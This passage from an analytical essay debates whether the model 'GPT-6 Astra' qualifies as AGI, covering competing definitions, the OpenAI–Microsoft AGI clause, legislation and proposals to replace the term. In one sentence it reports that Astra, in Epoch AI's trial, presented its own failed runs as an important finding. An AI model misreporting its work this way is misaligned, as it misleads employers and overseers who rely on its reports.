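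On the day of Astra's release, Marcus (2026) called the model impressive in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* but expected it to have many problems with open-ended real-world tasks. He wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had yet succeeded at any of the ten tasks. At least two now look closer to being achieved than that suggests. Learning the games in ARC-AGI-3 is a small-scale version of the video game task. Within days of the release, OpenAI disclosed that Astra had converted a major new proof into a form that a computer could check, though the bet requires success on all 20 of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics.

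### Model, system or company?

The new proof is OpenAI's proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, the question of whether the equations for fluid flow always have well-behaved solutions. The AGI Society reports that an internal OpenAI model, more capable than Astra, found the proof. Astra then formalized and verified it. The proof is evidence of what OpenAI can build, but it doesn't show that Astra could have found it.

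When a company announces several achievements at once, they may come from different models, and the company may not have one system that can do them all. Most definitions of AGI are about a single system, although OpenAI's charter might count the models together. Marcus and Brundage rule out ten completely separate systems but allow some tailoring to each task.

Several parts of a single AI system could contribute to its performance. Burnell and colleagues, who would test the whole system, point out that the brain has specialized parts too. Nobody tests those separately before calling a person intelligent. Under their approach, however, the assessment of a model depends on its harness. Astra, for example, scored 62.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with different harnesses.

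A tool can also change what a test measures. Burnell and colleagues point out that if a system searches the internet during a test of historical knowledge, the result shows how well it can search rather than what it remembers. They suggest giving the same tools to the people it is compared with, which makes the comparison fair, though the test still doesn't measure memory.

A harness deserves less credit when it contains part of the answer. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that independent researchers warn that Astra's record scores depend on heavy prompt optimization. That criticism would apply to a harness whose developers had worked out the games and written down how to win, but it doesn't apply to the 99.9% because the adapter contains no advice about the games.

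Under the bet's rough rule for drawing this line, developers may spend about $1 million on computing and ten person-weeks of effort on each task, but they may not build a completely bespoke system for it. Ten person-weeks is generous, though new employees also need training.

Some people argue that current models already have the raw intelligence for AGI and need only the right software around them. Todd replies that if nobody has built that software, nobody has built AGI. He is right if AGI means a working system. His reply doesn't count against Astra's higher score, because that score came from features that already existed.

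### Did AGI arrive before Astra?

Some researchers think AGI arrived several years earlier than Brockman and Huang say it did. In 2023, according to Scientific American, Microsoft researchers saw "sparks" of AGI in GPT-4. Later that year, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argued that AGI had already arrived, because language models could do things they had not been directly trained to do.

Agüera y Arcas still holds this view. He told Musser that "we got AGI when we started to have language". A language model learns only to predict the next word, but to do that well it has to learn a lot about the world. He therefore suggests that language is an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a system that masters it gains much broader abilities. He accepts that people are different, since someone with brain damage may lose the ability to speak but still be able to play chess or compose music. His argument is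 a good explanation of why chatbots can attempt almost anything, but it doesn't show that they do most things as well as people.

*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), a comment in *Nature*, made the stronger claim seven months before Astra's release. Two of its four authors are philosophers, and the others work in computer science and linguistics. They start from the premise that a generally intelligent system "can do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do" (quoted in Daily Nous, *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*). They think no single test can settle whether a system qualifies, but that evidence accumulates. They argue that we judge other people by their conversation and problem-solving, without looking inside their heads, and credit them with general intelligence on much weaker evidence than language models have provided.

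Much of their comment answers objections, and several of the answers assume a capability definition:

- *Models learn inefficiently.* Chen and colleagues reply that a chess master who took ten years to learn is as good as one who took a single year. Chollet would agree about their chess and deny that they are equally intelligent.
- *Models don't set their own goals.* They reply that an oracle that only answered questions would still be intelligent. It would not be "highly autonomous", as OpenAI's charter requires.
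- *Models have no bodies.* They reply that people would call an alien intelligent if it communicated only by radio. This is a good answer to the causal claim about embodiment, but the alien still couldn't make coffee.

A reader who prefers another definition can therefore accept most of their evidence and reject the conclusion. The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) objects that they slip from "general intelligence" to "AGI" as if the two were the same. The philosopher Edward Feser argues in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence* (Catholic World Report, 2026) that they need to establish what intelligence is before asking how to detect it.

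In a comment on Daily Nous, the philosopher Tim Maudlin objects to the comparison with how we judge other people. A shopper can usually tell at a glance whether a piece of fruit is real, but a glance would no longer be enough if she learned that many people had spent years making convincing fakes. Similarly, he argues, sensible answers are better evidence of intelligence when they come from a person than from a machine, because we know that other people have brains like ours. This is a strong reply to the claim that we credit people with intelligence on weaker evidence. A lawyer who writes a good brief can almost certainly remember last week's meeting, while a language model that writes one may not be able to. Testing machines on more things might solve that problem, but Maudlin thinks no amount of good output would be enough by itself, because it could come from a table of stored answers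 like the one Block described.

### A reply about reliability

*Nature* also published a short response by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus. The longer version, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, accuses Chen and colleagues of confusing good test results with flexibility in the real world. It also says that AGI originally meant robust, flexible competence, and that others later weakened the term by redefining it in economic terms. But Gubrud's 1997 definition was already partly about replacing people at work.

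Their argument about reliability is better. They describe an experiment in which language models and people rated the reliability of news sources. The final ratings often matched, but people became less confident when the evidence was thin or conflicting, while the models stayed confident even when told that the evidence was uncertain. A test that recorded only the ratings would not have shown this difference.

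GPT-6 Astra made a mistake of this kind in Epoch AI's trial, when it presented its own failed runs as an important finding. One example doesn't show how often this happens, but it is a reason for employers to keep checking the work. The small expected productivity gains that Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite are weaker evidence, because companies can be slow to adopt a technology that works.

They wrote before Astra came out, and part of their case is now out of date. They thought models generalized poorly to new situations, which ARC-AGI-3 tests, though only in short games. Todd's essay from early 2026 is also partly out of date. He found that AI fell short of AGI on four prominent definitions, partly because it often failed at simple web navigation, which is now one of Astra's strengths. He also mentioned projects longer than a couple of days and dealing with people trying to cheat the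 system, but Astra's published results provide little evidence on either. Todd quotes Demis Hassabis as saying, also in early 2026, that AGI "could arrive in 5 years".

### Creativity, efficient learning and an eight-year-old

Goertzel has used Astra and told Musser that it does nothing he couldn't do himself, though it works faster. He thinks it lacks a creative spark. But a human-level AGI wouldn't have to do anything Goertzel can't. His objection is stronger if he means that he still supplies the ideas and Astra only carries them out.

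Creativity is hard to test because people disagree about which new things are good. Burnell and colleagues leave it out of their ten faculties and instead propose testing abilities that contribute to it, such as producing a wide variety of ideas. A system could do well on such a test without ever having an idea worth pursuing, so a high score wouldn't be enough to answer Goertzel.

Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, objects to how much text and computing power current models need. He says a truly intelligent system would be more compact than a person, have read far less, and learn and reason much better. That standard is well above the human level, whereas Chollet requires only that a system learn as efficiently as people do. Astra could therefore meet Chollet's standard without meeting Bach's.

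Toby Walsh, of the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he was sure there are trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He is probably right, but how much this matters depends on the definition. Walsh's standard is matching *all* human cognitive abilities, and one such failure would show that Astra hasn't met it. Astra could still be a Competent AGI, which has to match skilled adults only on *most* cognitive tasks.

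### A verdict for each approach

| Approach | Threshold | Evidence on GPT-6 Astra | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Emerging AGI: at least equal to an unskilled person on most cognitive tasks. Competent AGI: at least the median of skilled adults | Outstanding in mathematics; met 65% of Epoch AI's standards for staff work; no agreed list of tasks | Emerging: met. Competent: undetermined |
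| Cognitive | Full marks on all ten abilities in the AGI score | No published score | Undetermined |
| Economic | Outperforms humans at most economically valuable work | No GDPval result; work that Epoch AI would have rejected or sent back | Not met |
| Learning | Learns any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can | Needs about as few actions as people in short games; no test over months | Undetermined |
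| Adaptation | Adapts at least as generally as a human scientist | The same games; no long trial with varied work | Undetermined |
| Embodiment | Does physical tasks as well as ordinary people, such as making coffee in a strange kitchen | No robot results; GPT-6.2 Astra, a later model, could not do the laundry in simulation | Not met |

Whether Astra counts as Competent AGI depends heavily on whom it is compared with. Few adults could write a research article that Epoch would publish, so Astra might do better at such work than most of the representative sample that Burnell and colleagues propose, but still fall short of the professionals with whom Morris and colleagues would compare it. The answer also depends on how many tasks count as "most". Astra may well qualify already if it only has to reach the median on just over half of cognitive tasks, but Epoch's results make that doubtful if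 it has to do so on nearly all of them.

Under the cognitive approach, the main choice is whether to count saved notes as memory. If they don't count, Astra probably falls short of a full score. Even if they do, someone still has to run the other tests.

Astra most clearly falls short of the economic definitions if they include physical work, since it can't clean a building or lift a patient. The evidence is weaker for office work, because Epoch's tasks came from one unusual workplace. But a system that outperformed people at most office work should be able to produce something an employer would accept, and Astra didn't in 11 attempts.

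Whether a system meets the learning definition also depends on whether physical skills count. Taken literally, "any skill a human can" includes loading a dishwasher, which even GPT-6.2 Astra failed to do in simulation. If only cognitive skills count, the remaining question is whether a system that learns a game in minutes could also learn a profession over several years.

The newer models don't change any of these verdicts. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 score higher than GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness, but in November neither met Epoch's standard for an employee. Mollick, whose definition covers only work at a computer, associates Fable 5.2 with "jagged AGI". On that view, an AGI can still have serious weaknesses. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig said something similar about much less capable models in 2023.

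## Who sets the definition, and whether to keep the term

Nobody has the authority to decide whether GPT-6 Astra is an AGI, and for most purposes nobody needs to. Until April 2026, an important exception was a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft under which Microsoft would have lost money and rights if AGI arrived.

### The AGI clause

Microsoft has put more than $13 billion into OpenAI since 2019, according to Fortune (2025), and received licences to its technology in return. Under the terms that VentureBeat quotes, those licences would not cover AGI. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, traces this exception to the first announcement of the partnership, in which OpenAI offered to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies". OpenAI later said that the six members of its nonprofit board would determine when it had reached AGI as its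 charter defines it.

The clause was supposed to stop Microsoft from misusing AGI, according to heise online's *General artificial intelligence*, a reasonable aim for a nonprofit that had promised to make AGI benefit everyone. But it also gave OpenAI leverage over its largest investor. In *OpenAI and Microsoft Duel Over AGI in High-Stakes Negotiation*, Holmes, Palazzolo and Efrati describe a board declaration of AGI as the only risk to Microsoft's access, which otherwise ran through 2030. Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI too early. The charter's wording gave the board plenty of room to do so, since "most economically valuable work" can be measured in tasks, hours or wages.

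In December 2024 The Information, a technology news site, reported that the companies had agreed in 2023 that OpenAI would have reached AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion in total. According to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*, the companies added this condition to wording much like the charter's, so a system would have had to meet both.

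The figure was based on a cap on what OpenAI's early investors could earn, not on a measure of intelligence. OpenAI could pay them in full once it reached that figure, so it was a sensible condition for investors to insist on. It also made it hard for OpenAI to justify declaring AGI early, because the company was losing about $5 billion a year and did not expect an annual profit until 2029.

As a definition of AGI, however, a profit threshold has the same faults as other tests based on money, since a product can earn billions without being intelligent and competition can drive down the earnings of an intelligent one. The threshold was also less exact than it looks, because it depended on the ability to generate a profit rather than on profit already recorded in a company's accounts. That ability has to be forecast, and the two companies could have made very different forecasts.

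In October 2025 the companies signed a new agreement. OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Less depended on the verdict than before, because Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including models built after AGI. But AGI would still have ended three things:

- OpenAI's payments to Microsoft, which Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* put at roughly 20% of revenue
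- Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would otherwise last until 2030
- Microsoft's exclusive right to offer OpenAI's models to software developers through its cloud service, Azure

A panel removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but it still needs a definition to apply. Transformer pointed out that nobody had explained which definition the panel would use. The companies said in February 2026 that the contractual definition had not changed, but they did not publish it. Without a precise definition, the answer would have depended on who was on the panel. An economist who wanted to see AI doing people's jobs and a computer scientist who cared about learning new games could both be independent and still disagree about Astra.

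The panel never had to rule. In April 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments would continue through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft would keep its licence through 2032, but the licence would no longer be exclusive. The announcement did not mention AGI, and both Willison and Directions on Microsoft (2026) concluded that the clause was gone. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*, the companies renegotiated because OpenAI wanted to sell its products through Amazon's cloud, not because they had quarrelled over what AGI means.

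Dates, such as 2030, and a cap on payments are easy to apply because they leave little room for dispute. But they don't serve the clause's original purpose, since Microsoft will have a licence even if OpenAI builds an extremely powerful system in 2028. The change also lowered the financial stakes of claiming to have reached AGI. When Brockman said in September that OpenAI had done so, his opinion had no effect on what the company owed Microsoft. Five months earlier, a formal declaration would have gone to the panel, with a large share of revenue at stake.

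### Does any law define AGI?

No law in force appears to define AGI. The closest American law comes is a section of the annual defence act, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (U.S. Congress, 2025). It required the Pentagon to set up a committee to plan for AI more advanced than any that exists, including systems that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence". The committee must also consider whether adversaries are pursuing AGI. The section defines "artificial intelligence" and "innovation ecosystem", but not AGI.

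An earlier bill for a very similar committee, the U.S. Congress's *S. 2604* (2025), did define AGI, as systems with "the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks", as distinct from narrow systems built for specific tasks. This is a capability definition, and it has the usual problem of not specifying how many tasks count as "most".

Leaving the definition out probably did little harm. The committee's remit covers any system more advanced than today's, whatever people call it, and its main duties are to develop policy and report to Congress by the end of January 2027. A missing definition would matter much more in a law that required AGI developers to get a licence or pay a tax.

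Other people still have to explain the term, and they may define it differently. DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025) used a definition from IBM, which sells AI. That definition requires AI to match or exceed people's cognitive abilities "across any task", a far stricter standard than "most".

Legislators who want to regulate broadly capable AI can also use the European Union's category of "general-purpose" AI, which focuses on models with many different uses. Regulators can apply this category without deciding whether a model is as intelligent as a person. Aspen Digital finds that it is one of four families that cover nearly all existing and proposed legal definitions of AI.

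### Should AGI be the goal of AI research?

In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue that the field should give up AGI as its guiding goal. They describe six "traps" that they think discussion of AGI makes worse. One is the illusion of consensus, in which researchers assume they share a goal because they use the same word for it.

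Another is "generality debt", in which developers rely on a tool's flexibility to put off difficult decisions. A company might release a chatbot that can discuss anything before it has decided whether the chatbot should advise teenagers about drug doses. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also list eight things that machine learning researchers have meant by generality, including the variety of tasks a system can do, the variety of data it can handle and its performance on data it was not trained on.

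Their objection about values is more fundamental, because any definition of intelligence has to select the abilities that matter, and people select them according to what they value. The charter, for example, counts only paid work. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that universal intelligence is not neutral, although its proponents present it that way. The argument is a good one, since Legg and Hutter chose to give simple environments more weight.

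One reply is that a concept can depend on values and still be a useful goal. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues compare intelligence with health, which doctors still try to improve. But the comparison also supports their argument, because medical trials measure specific outcomes, such as blood pressure or survival, rather than "health". Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want AI researchers to adopt similarly specific goals. They also accept that some people who pursue AGI avoid the illusion of consensus, and they credit Morris and colleagues with calling for open investigation of the disagreements.

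Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also warn that luck and financial incentives can make a goal popular when it has little merit. For decades, researchers neglected neural networks for reasons that turned out to be mistaken. Defenders of AGI as a goal can cite the same history. OpenAI set out to build AGI and produced ChatGPT, and a committee choosing sensible, specific goals in 2015 might never have picked predicting the next word. But AlphaFold came from work on one specific problem, the shapes of proteins. These examples are a good argument for pursuing many goals at once, which Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also recommend, but not for excluding AGI from those goals.

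### Whom the term serves

Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, object that the term is vague in ways that suit its promoters. They cite Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, who said he had no "one-sentence, pithy definition" of AGI, and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, who said people shouldn't worry about AI's emissions because AGI would solve climate change. In their view, such promises helped to justify public support for the AI industry and a proposed ten-year ban on state regulation of AI.

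Schmidt's argument shows how a vague term can mislead. AGI might arrive soon if it only has to match the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, but such a system might be no better at stopping climate change than the millions of skilled adults already alive. A machine that could solve climate change would have to be much more capable, and might take much longer to build. Someone who doesn't say which kind of system they mean can attach the benefits of the more capable one to the early arrival date of the less capable one.

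Still, the term AGI can be meaningful even if it serves the people who promote it. People who want to slow AI development also use it, and their interests differ from those of the companies building it. Vagueness doesn't suit everyone in the industry either, and people with money at stake tend to want a more precise definition. Vagueness in the AGI clause helped OpenAI at Microsoft's expense, and the two companies first added a numerical threshold and then a panel.

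Part of Hanna and Bender's case is also out of date. They describe chatbots as proficient only at predicting words from other words. That fairly describes how language models begin their training, but the models of 2026 also prove theorems and operate simulated robots.

### Is AGI a milestone?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AGI with the atomic bomb in AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone*. The bomb was a clear milestone because nobody could mistake the explosion and because it had immediate consequences. They expect neither to be true of AGI. Their argument is roughly this:

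1. People care about AGI because of the effects they expect it to have.
2. Those effects depend on how businesses, laws and institutions adapt, which usually takes decades.
3. To be usable when a system comes out, a definition has to describe the system itself.
4. No definition can therefore tell us, when a system comes out, whether it will transform the world.

In one of their examples, whether an AI can outperform a medical researcher depends partly on whether society lets it run large experiments on people, and no laboratory test of the AI can settle that.

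The second premise is plausible for economic growth but less so for some kinds of harm. A hospital may need years to reorganize its work around AI, but a criminal gang needs only a few days to use a system that can break into the hospital's computers. Narayanan and Kapoor reply to such worries by distinguishing capability, which belongs to the system, from power, which depends on what people allow it to do. They criticize Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, for mixing the two in his definition of "powerful AI", which includes both proving theorems and taking actions on the internet. The distinction is useful, but while a company can restrict what a model does on its own servers, it has much less control over a copy that someone else is running.

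Even so, this objection does not make AGI a milestone, because a system can be dangerous to hospitals without being general. Narayanan and Kapoor do want early warning of AI that repeatedly improves itself, but they point out that a system could be an AGI without being close to that, or the other way round.

They also wrote in 2025 that a company's declaration of AGI would have no implications for businesses. That was not quite true then, because a declaration by OpenAI could have ended some of Microsoft's rights, but it has been closer to the truth since April 2026.

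### A direction from far away

In June 2026 the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving defended the term AGI by comparing it to a region whose borders are disputed but whose direction is clear from far away. A driver leaving Hamburg for the Alps knows to go south, even if geographers disagree about where the Alps begin.

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, agrees that the term AGI was once useful despite being vague. She calls the concept a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas. When every AI system was narrow, people could use the term to refer to something much more capable, and it didn't matter which of those ideas they had in mind. The leading systems now meet some definitions of AGI but not others, so it matters which definition people mean.

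Recent claims support Toner. In April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026, serious people announced that AGI had arrived, while others thought it was at least a decade away. If three people at a meeting take AGI to mean a chatbot with tools, an AI that could run civilization alone and a conscious copy of the human brain, they may not notice that they are discussing different things.

Irving's comparison still works for some purposes. A school can tell pupils that AI companies are trying to build "AGI" and be understood well enough. The term is much less useful to a government deciding what to do next year.

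### An essentially contested concept

In 1956 the philosopher W. B. Gallie proposed that some disputes over words never end, even when everyone is competent and well informed. He called the concepts behind them "essentially contested". Democracy is a standard example. One person judges it mainly by regular elections, another by equality between citizens, and a third by participation in decisions. All three can agree on every fact about a country and still disagree about how democratic it is.

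According to Aguilera Briones, AGI has several of the features that Gallie described. Calling a system an AGI credits it with an achievement as well as describing it. The concept has several parts, such as breadth, autonomy and learning, and people weigh them differently. New systems can change how people apply the term. Each side also knows that others dispute its usage.

One of Gallie's conditions is an original example that all sides accept, and Aguilera Briones leaves open whether AGI has one. The human mind is the obvious candidate because most definitions use people as their standard, but not all sides accept it, since Goldfeder and colleagues deny that human intelligence is general.

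If AGI is essentially contested, better AI will not by itself end the argument. The reaction to Astra fits that prediction, because hardly anyone disputed its test results but people still disagreed about what to call it. However, AGI differs from democracy in that it is easy to imagine an example that would satisfy nearly everyone, a machine that could do every job, learn any skill as quickly as a person and make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen. Philosophers might still argue about whether it understood anything, but most of the present disagreements would be over. Those disagreements may therefore last only while machines meet some definitions and not others.

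Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite an argument that disagreement over the concept of privacy is desirable because it lets the concept adapt as technology changes. The same may be true of AGI when researchers discuss it as an idea, but not when the term appears in a contract, because the parties need to know what they have agreed to.

### Auditing a definition

If people can't agree on a definition, they can at least ask where each one comes from. Aguilera Briones proposed a procedure for this in June 2026, the Definitional Alignment Framework for AGI (DAF-AGI). It begins by rating a definition as low, partial or high on five criteria:

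- whether competent people could agree on the result of a test
- whether it requires breadth, with the range of tasks fixed in advance
- whether it specifies how much autonomy a system needs
- whether it names the standard or the people to compare the system with
- whether its meaning stays the same over time

There is no total score. A separate audit then covers who wrote the definition, who certifies that a system has met it, who may revise it, who gains from the verdict, and what outside check exists. The AGI clause is an example of what such an audit can reveal.

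| Question | Before October 2025 | October 2025 to April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote it? | OpenAI wrote the charter; the two companies reportedly added the profit threshold in 2023 | The two companies, in a contract they did not publish |
| Who gains? | OpenAI from an early declaration, Microsoft from a late one | The same, but with less at stake |
| Who certifies? | OpenAI's board | OpenAI declares, and the panel verifies |
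| What outside check is there? | None that the companies made public | The panel |
| Who may revise it? | The two companies | The two companies |

The panel improved two of the five answers, but the companies could still rewrite the definition whenever both agreed to. Nobody else had a say, although OpenAI's stated mission is to benefit all of humanity.

Aguilera Briones treats the audit as evidence about whether a definition is fit to serve as a public standard. He accepts that a bad result does not make a definition false, since a company may profit from a sensible one. He is particularly concerned about countries that import their definitions. A government can store its data at home and build its own computing centres, and still regulate AI by categories that a foreign company wrote. In his view, having its own ministry write the definition would not be enough unless the public could challenge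 it.

As a demonstration, he tested the claim that current AI is AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Definitions based on performance supported the claim, but those based on levels of capability, human cognitive abilities or efficient learning did not. Economic definitions gave no clear answer.

The scheme remains untested. Aguilera Briones chose the definitions, scored them and ran the demonstration alone, and he says that other people need to try it. They might well score the definitions differently. For example, he rates OpenAI's charter only "partial" on autonomy on the grounds that it does not state a position, but the charter's definition begins with the words "highly autonomous". The audit questions look more useful than the ratings because most of them have factual answers that anyone can check.

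### What could replace the term

Toner suggests naming the specific development one has in mind. Someone who expects AI to speed up its own progress can talk about fully automated AI research. Someone worried about permanent job losses can talk about AI that is as adaptable as people, and someone worried about losing control can talk about AI that no longer needs humans to supply its energy and chips. Each of these descriptions makes clear why the development would matter, which the term AGI does not.

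People can also disagree about where a named threshold lies. AI research might count as fully automated when no human writes code, or only when no human chooses the experiments. But this disagreement is much smaller than the one over AGI, and people can settle it without first agreeing on what intelligence is. For readers who find such terms too abstract, Toner suggests more vivid events, such as civilization's energy output growing tenfold every year. That growth would be impossible to miss, but it would come far too late to help anyone prepare.

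For AI far beyond today's, she recommends "superintelligence", which she thinks is still distant enough to work as a direction. But the word may not keep that meaning. *'Super Intelligence'* (Croxton, 2026) reports that Donald Trump began trying to rebrand AI in general as "Super Intelligence" in September 2026. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) describes a "super intelligence" executive order that the White House presented a week later. If the word comes to mean any AI at all, it will be even less precise than AGI.

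Another option, proposed by Burnell and colleagues, is to publish a profile of a system's abilities without an overall verdict. An employer could see from a profile that a system reasons well but has a poor memory, and decide which work to give it. Profiles suit systems with uneven abilities better than any single label. However, they are expensive to produce, and they can't trigger anything by themselves. A contract that depended on a profile would still have to set a threshold for the scores.

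Tests for specific risks are the narrowest alternative. Evaluators might check whether a model can break into a well-defended network or help a novice make a dangerous virus, and the developer could agree in advance what to do if it can. Such tests should err on the side of caution, because a false alarm usually does less harm than a missed danger. Aguilera Briones similarly argues that a definition can tolerate false positives if it is meant to trigger protective action, but not if it is meant to settle a contract. A company that used the same definition of AGI for both purposes would have to accept either late warnings or unfair payments.

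Risk tests cover only the dangers someone has thought of. A model could pass every test and still put millions of people out of work.
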